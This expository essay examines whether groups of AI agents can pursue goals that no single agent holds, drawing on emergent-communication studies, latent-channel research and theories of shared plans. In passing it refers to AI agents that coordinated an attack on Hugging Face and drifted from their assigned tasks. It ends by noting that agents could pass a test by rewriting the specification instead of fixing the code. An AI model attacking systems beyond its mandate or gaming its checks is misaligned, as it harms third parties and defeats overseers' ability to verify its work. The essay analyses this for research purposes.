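About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model, which makes the first explanation hard to rule out. Copies of a model may produce the same unusual plan without communicating, because they have had the same training and face similar tasks. Agreement between them is therefore much weaker evidence that an aim spread than agreement between people would be.

It may also be hard to tell what a message contributed. The founder's first message was a few abbreviated words asking for ideas. Wijk and colleagues note that agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. A message might then prompt an agent to form an aim that its training had already made likely. An investigator who found the aim in the agent's reasoning just after it read the message could easily conclude that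 the message had supplied the aim.

The transcripts can't settle this, because Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only from agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Comparing the agents that used the board with agents that had the same tasks but never found it would help show what the board added.

An experiment could separate the explanations more directly. Suppose researchers ask a group of agents to look after an archive, and an entry in their shared memory says that readers should be able to find any document by its date. The explanations predict different results:

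| Change | Every agent already has the aim | The aim spreads from some agents | Only the store holds the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the store | All agents keep the aim | Only agents that formed it themselves keep it | The group stops pursuing it |
| Change "date" to "author" in the store | Agents still organise by date | Readers switch to organising by author | The group switches, but no agent represents the new aim |
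| Use a different model | The aim may disappear | New agents adopt it if they read it | The group still pursues it if the new agents use the store in the same way |

The new outcome would have to be one the agents were unlikely to choose for themselves. Otherwise, a switch to organising by author might reflect their training rather than the entry. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use that model either. Even with another model, the last column of the table would be hard to confirm, because an agent can have an aim it doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

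## Messages that learning agents invent

The agents on the 2026 message board wrote in English, whose words already had meanings. Researchers who study emergent communication instead give several agents a channel that carries symbols with no set meaning, train the agents together and reward them for succeeding at a task. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which success depends on information that only another agent has, and nobody tells the agents what to say. If their messages come to stand for a goal, it is because of how the agents have learned to use them.

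### How a symbol gets a meaning

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) adapts a signalling game from the philosopher David Lewis for two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. Both see the same two pictures, such as a cat and a car. Only the sender is told which picture is the target, and it sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver sees the pictures in random order and picks one after getting the symbol. Both networks get a reward of 1 if it picks the target and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the choices that earned a reward more likely.

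Suppose the sender has only two symbols, A and B, and by chance starts by sending A for 60% of cats and 40% of cars. If cats and cars are the target equally often, a receiver that picks the cat after getting A will be right 60% of the time. This earns more reward than picking the car, so training makes the receiver pick the cat after A more often. The sender then earns more by sending A for cats, so it does that more often too. These changes reinforce each other until A always goes with cats. If the sender had started with the opposite bias, A would have gone with cars.

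Lazaridou and colleagues used photographs of 463 kinds of object. After 50,000 training games, every version of the pair picked the right picture in at least 99% of tests. Some senders used as many as 58 symbols, but others used only two, which seemed to roughly separate living things from non-living ones. That distinction can't fully explain the pairs' accuracy, because it wouldn't help in choosing between a cat and a dog.

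It is also unclear whether A is a report that the target is the cat or an instruction to pick the cat. We can't tell which from the game, because the receiver has only one useful response to each report.

### Symbols for places, actions and agents

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave agents goals to communicate. The agents moved about a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal that specified an action (going somewhere, looking somewhere or doing nothing), a place, and the agent that should act. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark. The blue agent had no direct access to this goal, but all the agents shared one reward, so the red agent benefited from communicating it. The red agent couldn't send coordinates, because each agent's view of the surface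 was rotated differently.

The agents could use up to 20 symbols, but a penalty discouraged large vocabularies. They developed separate symbols for the actions and the landmark colours and, in larger groups, for one another. In one typical exchange, an agent sent symbols that the researchers translated as "go to", "red" and "blue agent". With only two agents, "go to" came first, because the listener could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. In tests, the average reward was −0.392 with the symbols and −0.920 without them (closer to zero is better).

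When the researchers removed the symbols but let the agents see one another, an agent would look towards the intended landmark or go there to lead the other. If the listener could neither see nor receive symbols, the other agent pushed it to the right place. These behaviours all served the same goal, but the agents seem to have learned each one through training rather than improvised it when the usual channel failed.

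This is a clear case of invented messages that carry goals. But the researchers supplied each goal to one of the agents, so a member of the group represented it before any agent sent a symbol. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes the codes invented in this and similar early work as often brittle and hard to interpret.

### Codes that work without describing anything

Invented codes rarely resemble human language unless researchers push them in that direction. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one agent questioned another about a hidden object. There were 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The questioner had to learn two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, in two rounds of one symbol each. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were then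 tested on the rest.

With 64 symbols available to each agent, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. This worked almost perfectly in training but succeeded only 25.6% of the time with new objects, for which the agents had no agreed code. The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way, and the answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first. Finally, the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and wiped the answerer's memory between rounds. The questioner then used one symbol to ask about colour, and a particular reply to it always meant blue. Success with new objects rose to 74.4%.

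Later researchers found other ways to encourage such codes. One is iterated learning, in which each generation of agents learns its code from a limited sample of the previous generation's messages. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) reports that highly compositional codes, which build meanings out of reusable parts, can emerge this way and work better on examples the agents haven't seen.

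The agents in Kottur and colleagues' first experiment could communicate that an object was blue without having a symbol for "blue", so an investigator who looked for that symbol could have missed the ability. An investigator can also give a symbol a meaning it doesn't have. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the picture game and measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's internal representations and in the receiver's. The two sets of similarities matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98. But each network's correlation with the original input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects, was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had become very different for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly identical.

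Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on photographs still picked the right input 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. So the sender seems to use symbols to compare the two inputs, as in "the brighter one", rather than to describe what either depicts. Such comparisons would also explain how some of Lazaridou and colleagues' senders managed with two symbols.

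*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) notes that agents can succeed at communication games just by encoding low-level details of a picture, and looks for conditions that lead them to communicate what the picture shows. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that most studies of these games give agents the output of a fixed vision network, so they can show how a code relates to that output but not to the agents' own perception.

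### Messages that change nothing

A message can contain information that no listener uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as an agent's messages depending on what it observes or does, and positive listening as messages changing what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents with partly conflicting interests on games in which each agent chose one of two, four or eight actions. Both agents could see the table of payoffs, which changed at random every round, and they exchanged symbols before acting.

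The agents appeared to be announcing their plans, since an agent's symbol helped predict its own next action. Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while a program replaced each symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent. The link between the symbol an agent sent and its next action was just as strong.

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between an agent's symbol and its next action | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
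| The same link when random symbols replaced the messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| The same link when separate networks chose symbols and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Games in which changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The symbols reflected the coming action because each agent chose both using the same internal layers. Training had shaped these layers to separate situations that called for different actions, so the link appeared even when the agents received no reward for it. It almost disappeared when agents used separate networks to choose the symbol and the action. The listeners also had little use for the messages, because they could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table.

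To detect listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed changing a message and measuring how much the other agent's choice changes, which they call the causal influence of communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adopted the distinction and the measure. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trained a program to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This method can mislead. If two agents chasing the same prey both see it, one agent's message about the prey will predict the other's movements even if the other ignores the message.

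Several recent papers focus on the code itself. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) adjusts a game's settings to produce codes useful for training models that will later learn human languages. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) introduces an algorithm that extracts rules of meaning from agents' messages. *SANEmerg* (2026) uses description length to estimate the complexity of the computation behind a code, and reports up to 28% better results than earlier methods with 46% less bandwidth. These tools can make a code easier to read or more efficient, but a well-structured code is not evidence that the listener depends on it.

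### Agents that exchange activations

Language-model agents can also communicate without words. Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), one model pauses partway through its computation, combines its activations with another model's and continues. This improved results by up to 27.0% over communication in text, with less than a quarter of the computing. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) sends one model's activations to another in place of a written plan, even between models from different developers. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent passes on its working memory of everything it has processed, so the next agent can continue without reprocessing it.

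Nobody can read such a message as a sentence, so it is tempting to judge it by its results. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show why that isn't enough. They gave the receiver either no message, the right message, or one that the sender had produced for a different problem in the same test. The wrong message has the same form as the right one, so comparing the two shows how much the content matters. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model on two sets of maths problems:

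| | Total effect of the right message | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, smaller model | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, larger model | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, smaller model | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the improvement remained when the message was about the wrong problem. On GSM8K, a helpful effect and a harmful one nearly cancelled out for the smaller model, so it seemed to gain almost nothing from communication. The GSM8K tests used just 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger, so the larger model's figures are particularly uncertain.

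Content mattered more in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks and revises it repeatedly until it has an answer. The researchers trained an extra component to compress one agent's intermediate state into four lists of 128 numbers and pass them to another agent. They gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with them, and only 46.8% with messages from a different question. The receiver must have been using the messages' content, because it did worse with the wrong messages than with none.

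### Recovering "shared thoughts"

*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents ThoughtComm, a method meant to find what several agents have in common before they speak. It joins the agents' internal states into one long list of numbers, then trains a network to compress the list into a set of hidden variables, called thoughts, and to reconstruct the agents' states from them. A thought counts as shared by two agents if it influences both of their states. For example, if one agent recommends driving to the airport because of heavy luggage and speed, and another recommends the train because of speed and punctuality, speed is a shared thought.

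Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ThoughtComm can separate the thoughts two agents share from those that only one of them has. They confirmed this on artificial data, where they knew the hidden variables in advance. They then tested groups of three language-model agents on maths problems, feeding the relevant thoughts back to each agent. On one set of problems, a small Qwen model answered 93.0% correctly with ThoughtComm, 75.8% with a rival multi-agent method and 43.6% as a single agent. But on another set, a Llama model scored 68.4% with ThoughtComm and 69.2% with the rival method.

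A shared thought in this sense need not be a shared goal. All the agents were working on the same problem, so a variable that influenced every agent might represent something in the problem instead. The main experiments measure accuracy and agreement, but don't test whether changing one recovered thought changes the agents' answers to match.

A shared thought also need not be one that either agent has. Suppose one agent's state is the sum of two hidden variables and the other's is the first variable minus the second. If the states are 4 and 2, the variables must be 3 and 1. Both variables influence both agents, so both count as shared, but nobody could work out either one from a single agent's state. ThoughtComm could therefore, in principle, recover information that no member of the group has. But it then gives the agents what it has recovered, so they may well represent it themselves afterwards.

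### From a readable message to a shared goal

To get from a readable message to a goal that belongs to the group, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The messages contain information about an outcome.
2. The agents that receive them use this information.
3. They use it to bring the outcome about.
4. The goal isn't simply the sender's.

Investigators often show that a network contains some information by training a probe, a small program that reads the information from the network's activations. But a probe can find information that doesn't affect what an agent does. To help their agents learn, for example, Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded each one for predicting the others' goals from their messages, but the agents didn't use these predictions to choose their actions. An investigator who found the red agent's goal among the blue agent's predictions would still have to show that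 the information affected the blue agent's actions by some other path.

Changing the message is a better test of whether agents use it, but it doesn't show that the message states a goal. Suppose a team of firefighting robots goes wherever one of them signals that it has seen smoke. If someone alters the signal, the team will go to the wrong building. The signal is still a report, so the team should leave when it finds no fire. If the robots had learned to treat the signal as an order to occupy the building, they would stay.

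An instruction for a single movement can also look like a goal. When two landmarks had the colour an agent named, the listeners in Mordatch and Abbeel's study went to a point between them. This may have been a sensible compromise if the reward depended on distance, but the symbol could also have just made the listener move towards anything of that colour. An investigator could test this by putting a wall in front of a single landmark. A listener that went round the wall would be treating the symbol as a destination, while one that kept pressing against it might only be following a direction.

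Even a message that passes these tests may express only the sender's goal. If the red agent wants the blue agent at the green landmark and says so, the goal has spread from one member to another, much as the plan to attack Hugging Face spread through the message board. In another case, two of Mordatch and Abbeel's agents asked a third to go to different landmarks, and it went somewhere in between, where neither had asked it to go. No such conflict had occurred in training. The two messages together determined where it went, and changing either one would presumably have moved it. But the third agent received both messages, so if it was aiming for that point, it represented that goal. If it was only responding to two opposing pulls, it is doubtful that anything was pursuing that point.

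### A target that only the messages together contain

The messages would meet the no-member condition only if they jointly specified a target and no agent received all of them. The answerer in Kottur and colleagues' second game used pairs of symbols that had meaning only together, but the same agent sent both. An experiment would have to divide the symbols among several senders and deliver them to different agents.

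Suppose a cart runs on a circular track with ten stations, numbered 0 to 9. A program gives sender A and sender B a random number from 0 to 9 each. During training, the program rewards the group when the cart stops at the station matching the last digit of the two numbers' sum. Sender A can message only a watcher, which sees the cart but can't move it. Sender B can message only a driver, which moves the cart but can't see it. The watcher can message the driver.

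One solution the agents might learn is for the watcher to subtract A's digit from the cart's position and send the result to the driver, adding ten if it is negative. The driver then subtracts B's digit in the same way and moves the cart back by that many stations. If the digits are 4 and 3, the target is station 7:

| | Cart's position | A's message | Watcher's message | B's message | Driver moves the cart back by | Cart stops at |
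|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Someone pushes the cart to station 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Someone changes A's message to 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The group returns the cart to station 7 after a disturbance, and goes to station 9 when someone edits one message. If something blocked the track, the driver could reach the same station by going forward round the circle. Together, the messages from A and B would meet the four conditions for a goal representation, as long as the agents kept acting on them. But each message alone is compatible with all ten stations. This is a stronger case than two sailors who each know one coordinate of a destination, because a latitude alone rules out most of the map.

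Researchers could test this with probes. A probe that received both senders' messages should identify the target, while one that examined any single agent should be right no more than one time in ten. A failed probe usually proves little, because the information might be present in a form the probe can't detect. Here, however, the random digits and the restricted channels would ensure that no agent had enough information. The watcher might learn the target by noticing where the cart kept stopping, but the researchers could prevent this by wiping the watcher's memory between moves, as Kottur and colleagues did with their answerer. After training, they could also turn off the program that calculated the reward, so that nothing outside the group calculated the target either.

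The restrictions are essential because agents that share a reward have an incentive to pass on what they know. If the watcher could forward A's digit to the driver, training might well produce a driver that knew the target. A successful result would show that a group can have a goal that none of its members represents, but not that groups of AI agents tend to develop such goals when they can communicate freely.

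None of these studies ran such an experiment, though others may have. Riedl's group-level measure is meant to detect information that agents carry only jointly, but every agent in his game aimed to hit the target. Another test by Gazzaev and colleagues comes closest. One agent knew which of ten slots in a table it needed, and the other had the table, which listed a code for each slot. With messages in both directions, the first agent gave the right code every time, compared with 9.8% of the time without messages. When the researchers changed the code in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time.

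Neither agent could have found the code alone, and changing one agent's contribution redirected the result. But the researchers had trained the channel to carry the slot and the code, so the agents didn't invent that use of it. The code was also an answer to report rather than an outcome to bring about, and the first agent had it by the end. To meet the no-member condition, the researchers would have to give the pair something to achieve and divide the first agent's job so that no agent ever combined the slot and the table.

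## Plans that several AI agents write together

Unlike a message, which an agent receives at one moment, a written plan can guide a group for days. Several agents can each write part of it, so the whole plan could describe an outcome that none of them has in mind. The best-known theories of shared plans predate language models and describe groups in which every member represents what the group is trying to do.

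### What the members of a group have to intend

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to get a ticket there and can't also buy one to Paris for the same dates. She can decide later how to get from the airport to her sister's house. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that people can act together by linking plans of this kind. On his account, two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

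- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends that the other's intention help to bring this about, which rules out taking the other there in the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other on the way.
- Each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal.
- Each is in a position to know all this.

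The travellers can have different reasons for going, and neither has to know every detail of the other's plans. But each has to represent the joint trip, so the no-member condition isn't met. Bratman allows that the more complicated parts may be only implicit in how people tend to react. He also offers his conditions as sufficient rather than necessary and accepts that other mechanisms might serve the same function, so his theory doesn't rule out a group that acts together without such intentions.

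In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) asked what keeps a group together when something goes wrong. In their example, a driver follows another until she knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where she lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding away. If the follower stops because of car trouble, the leader may think she has recognised the road and drive on without her.

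To prevent this, Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal. To have such a goal, p, two agents must start by mutually believing that p isn't yet true and that each of them wants to bring it about. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. After that, each may make a discovery that the other doesn't know about, so the definition requires them only to keep p as a "weak goal", and to go on mutually believing that they do. An agent has a weak goal if it is in one of these situations:

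- It wants to bring p about.
- It believes that p is already true and wants both agents to know.
- It believes that p is impossible and wants both agents to know.

These weak goals last until the agents mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. So when the follower recognises the road, she has to signal before turning off. The theory assumes that agents can always reach this mutual belief, which may not be true of AI agents if one crashes or a message is lost.

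Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint goal of this kind is also a goal of each member:

JPG(x, y, p) → PGOAL(x, p) and PGOAL(y, p).

JPG stands for a joint persistent goal and PGOAL for an individual one. If x has not concluded that p is true or impossible, the pair can't mutually believe either, so x must still have the weak goal. Since x has no discovery to report, that weak goal can only be to bring p about.

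*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) says that a convoy seems to act more like a single agent, with goals "over and above the individual ones". But in the 1990 theory by Levesque and colleagues, these goals reduce to the members' own states. Their first definition treated a pair of agents as one agent, but it failed because one member can discover something that the other doesn't know.

### A dinner that neither cook has planned in full

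*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) comes closer to describing a plan that no member has. In its example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's cooking, but they must avoid needing the same pan at the same time.

On the SharedPlans theory, a group has a plan for an action if its members meet three conditions. They mutually believe in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete. Each intends that the group do the action and that the others succeed in their parts. They also have plans, alone or together, for the parts. Kate's intention that Dan be able to make the lasagne doesn't directly commit her to working out how to make it, but it may lead her to leave him the pan.

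Kate and Dan can therefore each know only part of the recipe, but both represent the goal, because both intend that they make dinner. Grosz and Kraus avoid attributing a mental state to the group itself, partly because agents might then have to be designed together before they could work together.

Two of their other examples resemble the position of many AI agents. Kate buys a bicycle that comes in a box with instructions. She can have a partial plan to build it before she has read them, as long as she intends to find out how and has a complete plan for finding out. Similarly, an agent could have a plan when it knows only which file to open. In the other example, Dan gets his son to chop the onions for the lasagne. Dan has to believe that asking will work, intend to ask, and be committed to his son's success. The son could chop the onions without knowing what they are for.

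### Where language-model agents keep a plan

In a common design for language-model systems, a lead agent writes a plan, divides it into tasks and gives each task to another agent. The lead is in Dan's position and the other agents are in his son's. This plan fails the no-member condition, because the lead has to represent the outcome to write the plan.

The lead may also keep a task ledger, a running record of what it knows, what the agents have finished and what should happen next. This can help the lead notice that the work is stuck. But the lead itself compares the work with the goal, so the ledger doesn't give the group a goal that its members lack.

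Suppose the lead agent writes the plan and then stops running, while the other agents continue with only their own tasks. Perhaps no member now represents the outcome. But if nobody opens the plan, it can't guide the work either, and the agents may finish all their tasks without noticing that the results don't fit together.

Agents can choose tasks from a shared task list and add new ones. Such a list may contain only steps, without stating the goal they serve. For example, "Compress the images" and "Remove unused fonts" could both be steps in making a website faster or in cutting its hosting costs. An investigator who changed one of these items would change what an agent did next, but not necessarily what the group was trying to achieve.

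A specification is a better candidate because it describes the finished product. If many agents edit it, it may describe a product that none of them has thought about as a whole. But developers have good reason to let every agent read the whole document, because agents that can see one another's sections are less likely to write conflicting ones. An agent that has read and understood the whole specification represents the outcome, so the no-member condition fails again.

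### A store of people's goals

Plans like these usually cover a single project. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose a lasting store of goals that both people and AI systems could consult and update. They point out that people rarely tell an AI system why they want something. The best summary of a report, for example, depends on whether the reader is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project.

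In their proposal, each goal has entries for what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The "why" entry links the goal to a broader one and the "how" entry links it to smaller ones, so the goals form a network. The store would also show which goals a person stated and which an AI system only inferred.

A stated goal fails the no-member condition if the person who stated it counts as a member of the group. A goal can also be inferred. Suppose a system reads three colleagues' files and infers that their company aims to close a branch office. None of the three has considered closing it, but one has cut the branch's budget, another has moved its best staff and the third has let its lease run down. The system has mistaken actions that happen to converge for the pursuit of a shared goal. If AI agents read the entry recording this inference and began to arrange the closure, the mistake would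 create the goal that the system had wrongly inferred, although that system would also represent the goal.

Molinaro and colleagues want people to review inferred goals before AI systems rely on them. They warn that the evidence for a goal is mostly about what someone has already done, whereas a goal is about what that person wants to happen. They also cite a study by Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better formulated.

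### Agents that each see part of a task

Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, gives a mathematical model of groups whose members each see only some dimensions of a task. The paper compares them to the people who build a house, none of whom represents the entire job. The group has to pass four "gates":

- **Implementation:** the agents needed to carry out an action must all take part.
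- **Conception:** an agent can propose an action only if, as far as it can see, the action brings the goal closer.
- **Consent:** each agent that takes part must understand enough of what it is joining.
- **Verification:** for each requirement of the goal, some agent must see everything it needs to check it.

One of the paper's examples works like two agents moving a marker on a sheet of paper. The marker starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (1, 0). Agent 1 sees only how far right the marker is and can push it only up and to the right, at an angle of 20°. Agent 2 sees only its height and can push it only straight down.

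At the start, agent 2 sees nothing to do because the height is already correct. Agent 1 pushes the marker until it is one unit to the right, which also raises it by tan 20°, or about 0.36. Agent 2 now sees that the marker is too high and pushes it down to (1, 0). Each agent then checks the coordinate it can see. If the two had planned separately at the start and combined their plans, they would have failed, because agent 2's plan would have contained no actions.

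In the model, an agent's understanding of a move is the share of the move's squared length that lies in directions the agent can see. For agent 1's push, this share is cos² 20°, or about 0.88, and both agents require at least 0.8. Agent 2 sees all of its own push, but from its point of view, the marker has gone up and come back down, and the group has achieved nothing. Under a consent rule where agents judge the total change since the start instead of the next move, agent 2 would refuse to make the last push, because the total change would be a movement to the right, which it can't see.

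The model shows that a group can reach a goal none of its members could plan for alone, but it is less clear that none of them represents that goal. The goal and all the moves are public. An agent can perceive only its own dimensions, but it can calculate what has happened in the others. Agent 2 might therefore know that the target is (1, 0) in the way someone who has never seen colour can know that a wall should be red. Amornbunchornvej presents the paper's simulations as illustrations and leaves open whether real teams fail in the ways the model describes.

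The verification gate raises a problem for plans that several agents write. Amornbunchornvej proves that if a requirement depends on a dimension that no agent can see, the group can never validly declare that it has finished, even if it meets the requirement by luck. The paper's definitions imply that the same can happen when the agents together see every dimension. Suppose the marker's two coordinates had to add up to 1. Agent 1 sees one coordinate and agent 2 sees the other, so neither could check the sum. They would need another agent or a piece of equipment that could see both.

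### A specification that no agent reads

Suppose a village hall wants a booking system, and three agents each write a third of the specification and then the code for it. Agent A handles booking times and writes that a Saturday evening booking lasts four hours. Agent B handles prices and writes that the hall costs £15 an hour. Agent C handles cancellations and writes that people who cancel at least a week ahead get half their money back.

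A script merges the three parts into one file, which no agent reads. It uses the file to work out what the finished system should do, then runs tests. In one test, it books a Saturday evening, cancels eight days beforehand and checks the refund, which should be 4 × £15 × ½ = £30. No agent has written that figure, and the script never shows it to them. It reports only whether a result is right, too high or too low.

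Now suppose agent A's code records the length of a booking in minutes, while agent B's code expects hours. Each agent has done what its own third of the specification asks, but the system treats a 240-minute booking as 240 hours long and offers a refund of £1,800. The script reports that this is too high. Agent A may find the error and switch to hours. If it can't switch because the hall's calendar needs minutes, agent B can divide by 60 instead. The group can therefore reach the specified result in more than one way.

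To apply the editing test, an investigator changes the price in the merged file from £15 to £20. The script now expects a refund of £40 and reports that the price and the refund are both too low, until agent B raises the price. The investigator can then repeat the experiment with the comparison between the product and the merged file switched off from the start:

| Comparison | Price in the merged file | Refund in the finished system |
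|---|---|---|
| On | £15 | £30 |
| On | £20 | £40 |
| Off | £15 | £1,800 |
| Off | £20 | £1,800 |

When the comparison is on, the merged specification seems to meet the four conditions for a goal representation. It stands for a definite product, which may not exist yet. The gap between that product and the present one guides the agents' work, and editing the specification changes what they build. When the comparison is off, the file contains the same words but has no effect. The agents still pursue their own thirds of the specification, but nothing in the group works towards a system in which the thirds fit together.

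The edit might not be enough. If the script merges the three parts again before every test, it will overwrite the new price, and the investigator will have to change agent B's part instead. If the script worked out the expected results once and saved them, changing the specification will have no effect, because the goal is now held in the saved results. Agent B might also remember that it wrote £15 and report a mistake in the test, in which case its own goal would conflict with the one in the file.

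The example meets the no-member condition only on its weakest reading, because each agent represents a third of the product as something to build. A developer could get closer to the strictest reading by having other agents, which saw only the test results, do the programming. These agents would aim to pass the tests, much as the clerks in the warehouse aimed to subtract correctly. The script calculates the £30, so someone who counted it as a member could say that the condition fails. The person who ordered the system also had a goal, but it may have been no more specific than to get a working booking system.

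### Whether agents follow their plans

In the booking example, the script makes the agents respond to the specification. When nothing enforces a plan, an agent may write down a goal and then do something else. Molinaro and colleagues stress that representing a goal is different from acting in accordance with it. They cite several studies, including one by Arike and colleagues, of agents that drifted from their original objective over a long interaction. They therefore describe their store of goals as infrastructure for alignment, not a solution to it.

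The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. Many of the agents departed from the tasks OpenAI had set them, but one kept working towards an outcome another agent had assigned it in writing.

Agents can follow a plan without being guided by it, although drifting from the plan can show that it has stopped guiding them. Suppose a team of agents writes a plan with ten steps and carries out nine. If similar teams take the same nine steps after someone deletes their plan, the first team would probably have taken them anyway. The original request may have caused both the plan and the work.

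Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying the plan across similar teams. One team would keep its own plan, another would have none, and a third would have a plan with a different outcome. A fourth could get a plan for an unrelated project, since having any plan might make agents work more carefully. The plan matters as a goal only if the third team starts to pursue the new outcome.

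### Plans written to fit what happened

A sceptic could say that a group's plan often records or justifies what the group has already done. Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, show how easy it is to attribute joint goals to a group after it has acted. In their model, any decision a group can make counts as achieving some set of joint goals, even if every agent has pursued only its own interests.

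In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents end up refusing to cooperate although both would prefer that they both cooperated. One thing each agent wants is to avoid being the only one that cooperates. When both refuse, they satisfy these two desires, which therefore count as the pair's joint goals. But the pair would also have satisfied them if both agents had cooperated, so these goals only list the desires that happened to be satisfied and can't explain why the agents refused.

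An agent could produce a plan in much the same way, by finishing a task and then adding it to the list, already ticked off. The same problem can arise when an agent writes the plan first. It may write the plan because its instructions ask for one or a person has to approve it, and then never look at it again.

One way to tell whether a plan is acting as a goal is to see what the agents change when the plan and the work don't match. If they change the work, the plan is acting as a goal, and if they change the plan, it looks more like a record. But agents who are following a plan may also have good reasons to revise it. Grosz and Kraus expect agents to choose a new recipe when one of them can't do its part. If Dan's oven broke and the two cooks switched from lasagne to a stew, they would still be trying to make dinner. The investigator therefore has to check whether the agents are still pursuing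 the same outcome when they change the steps.

This matters most when agents can edit both the product and its specification. If the booking system fails a test because it offers a refund of £1,800, the agents can make the test pass either by correcting the code or by changing the specification so that £1,800 is the right answer.
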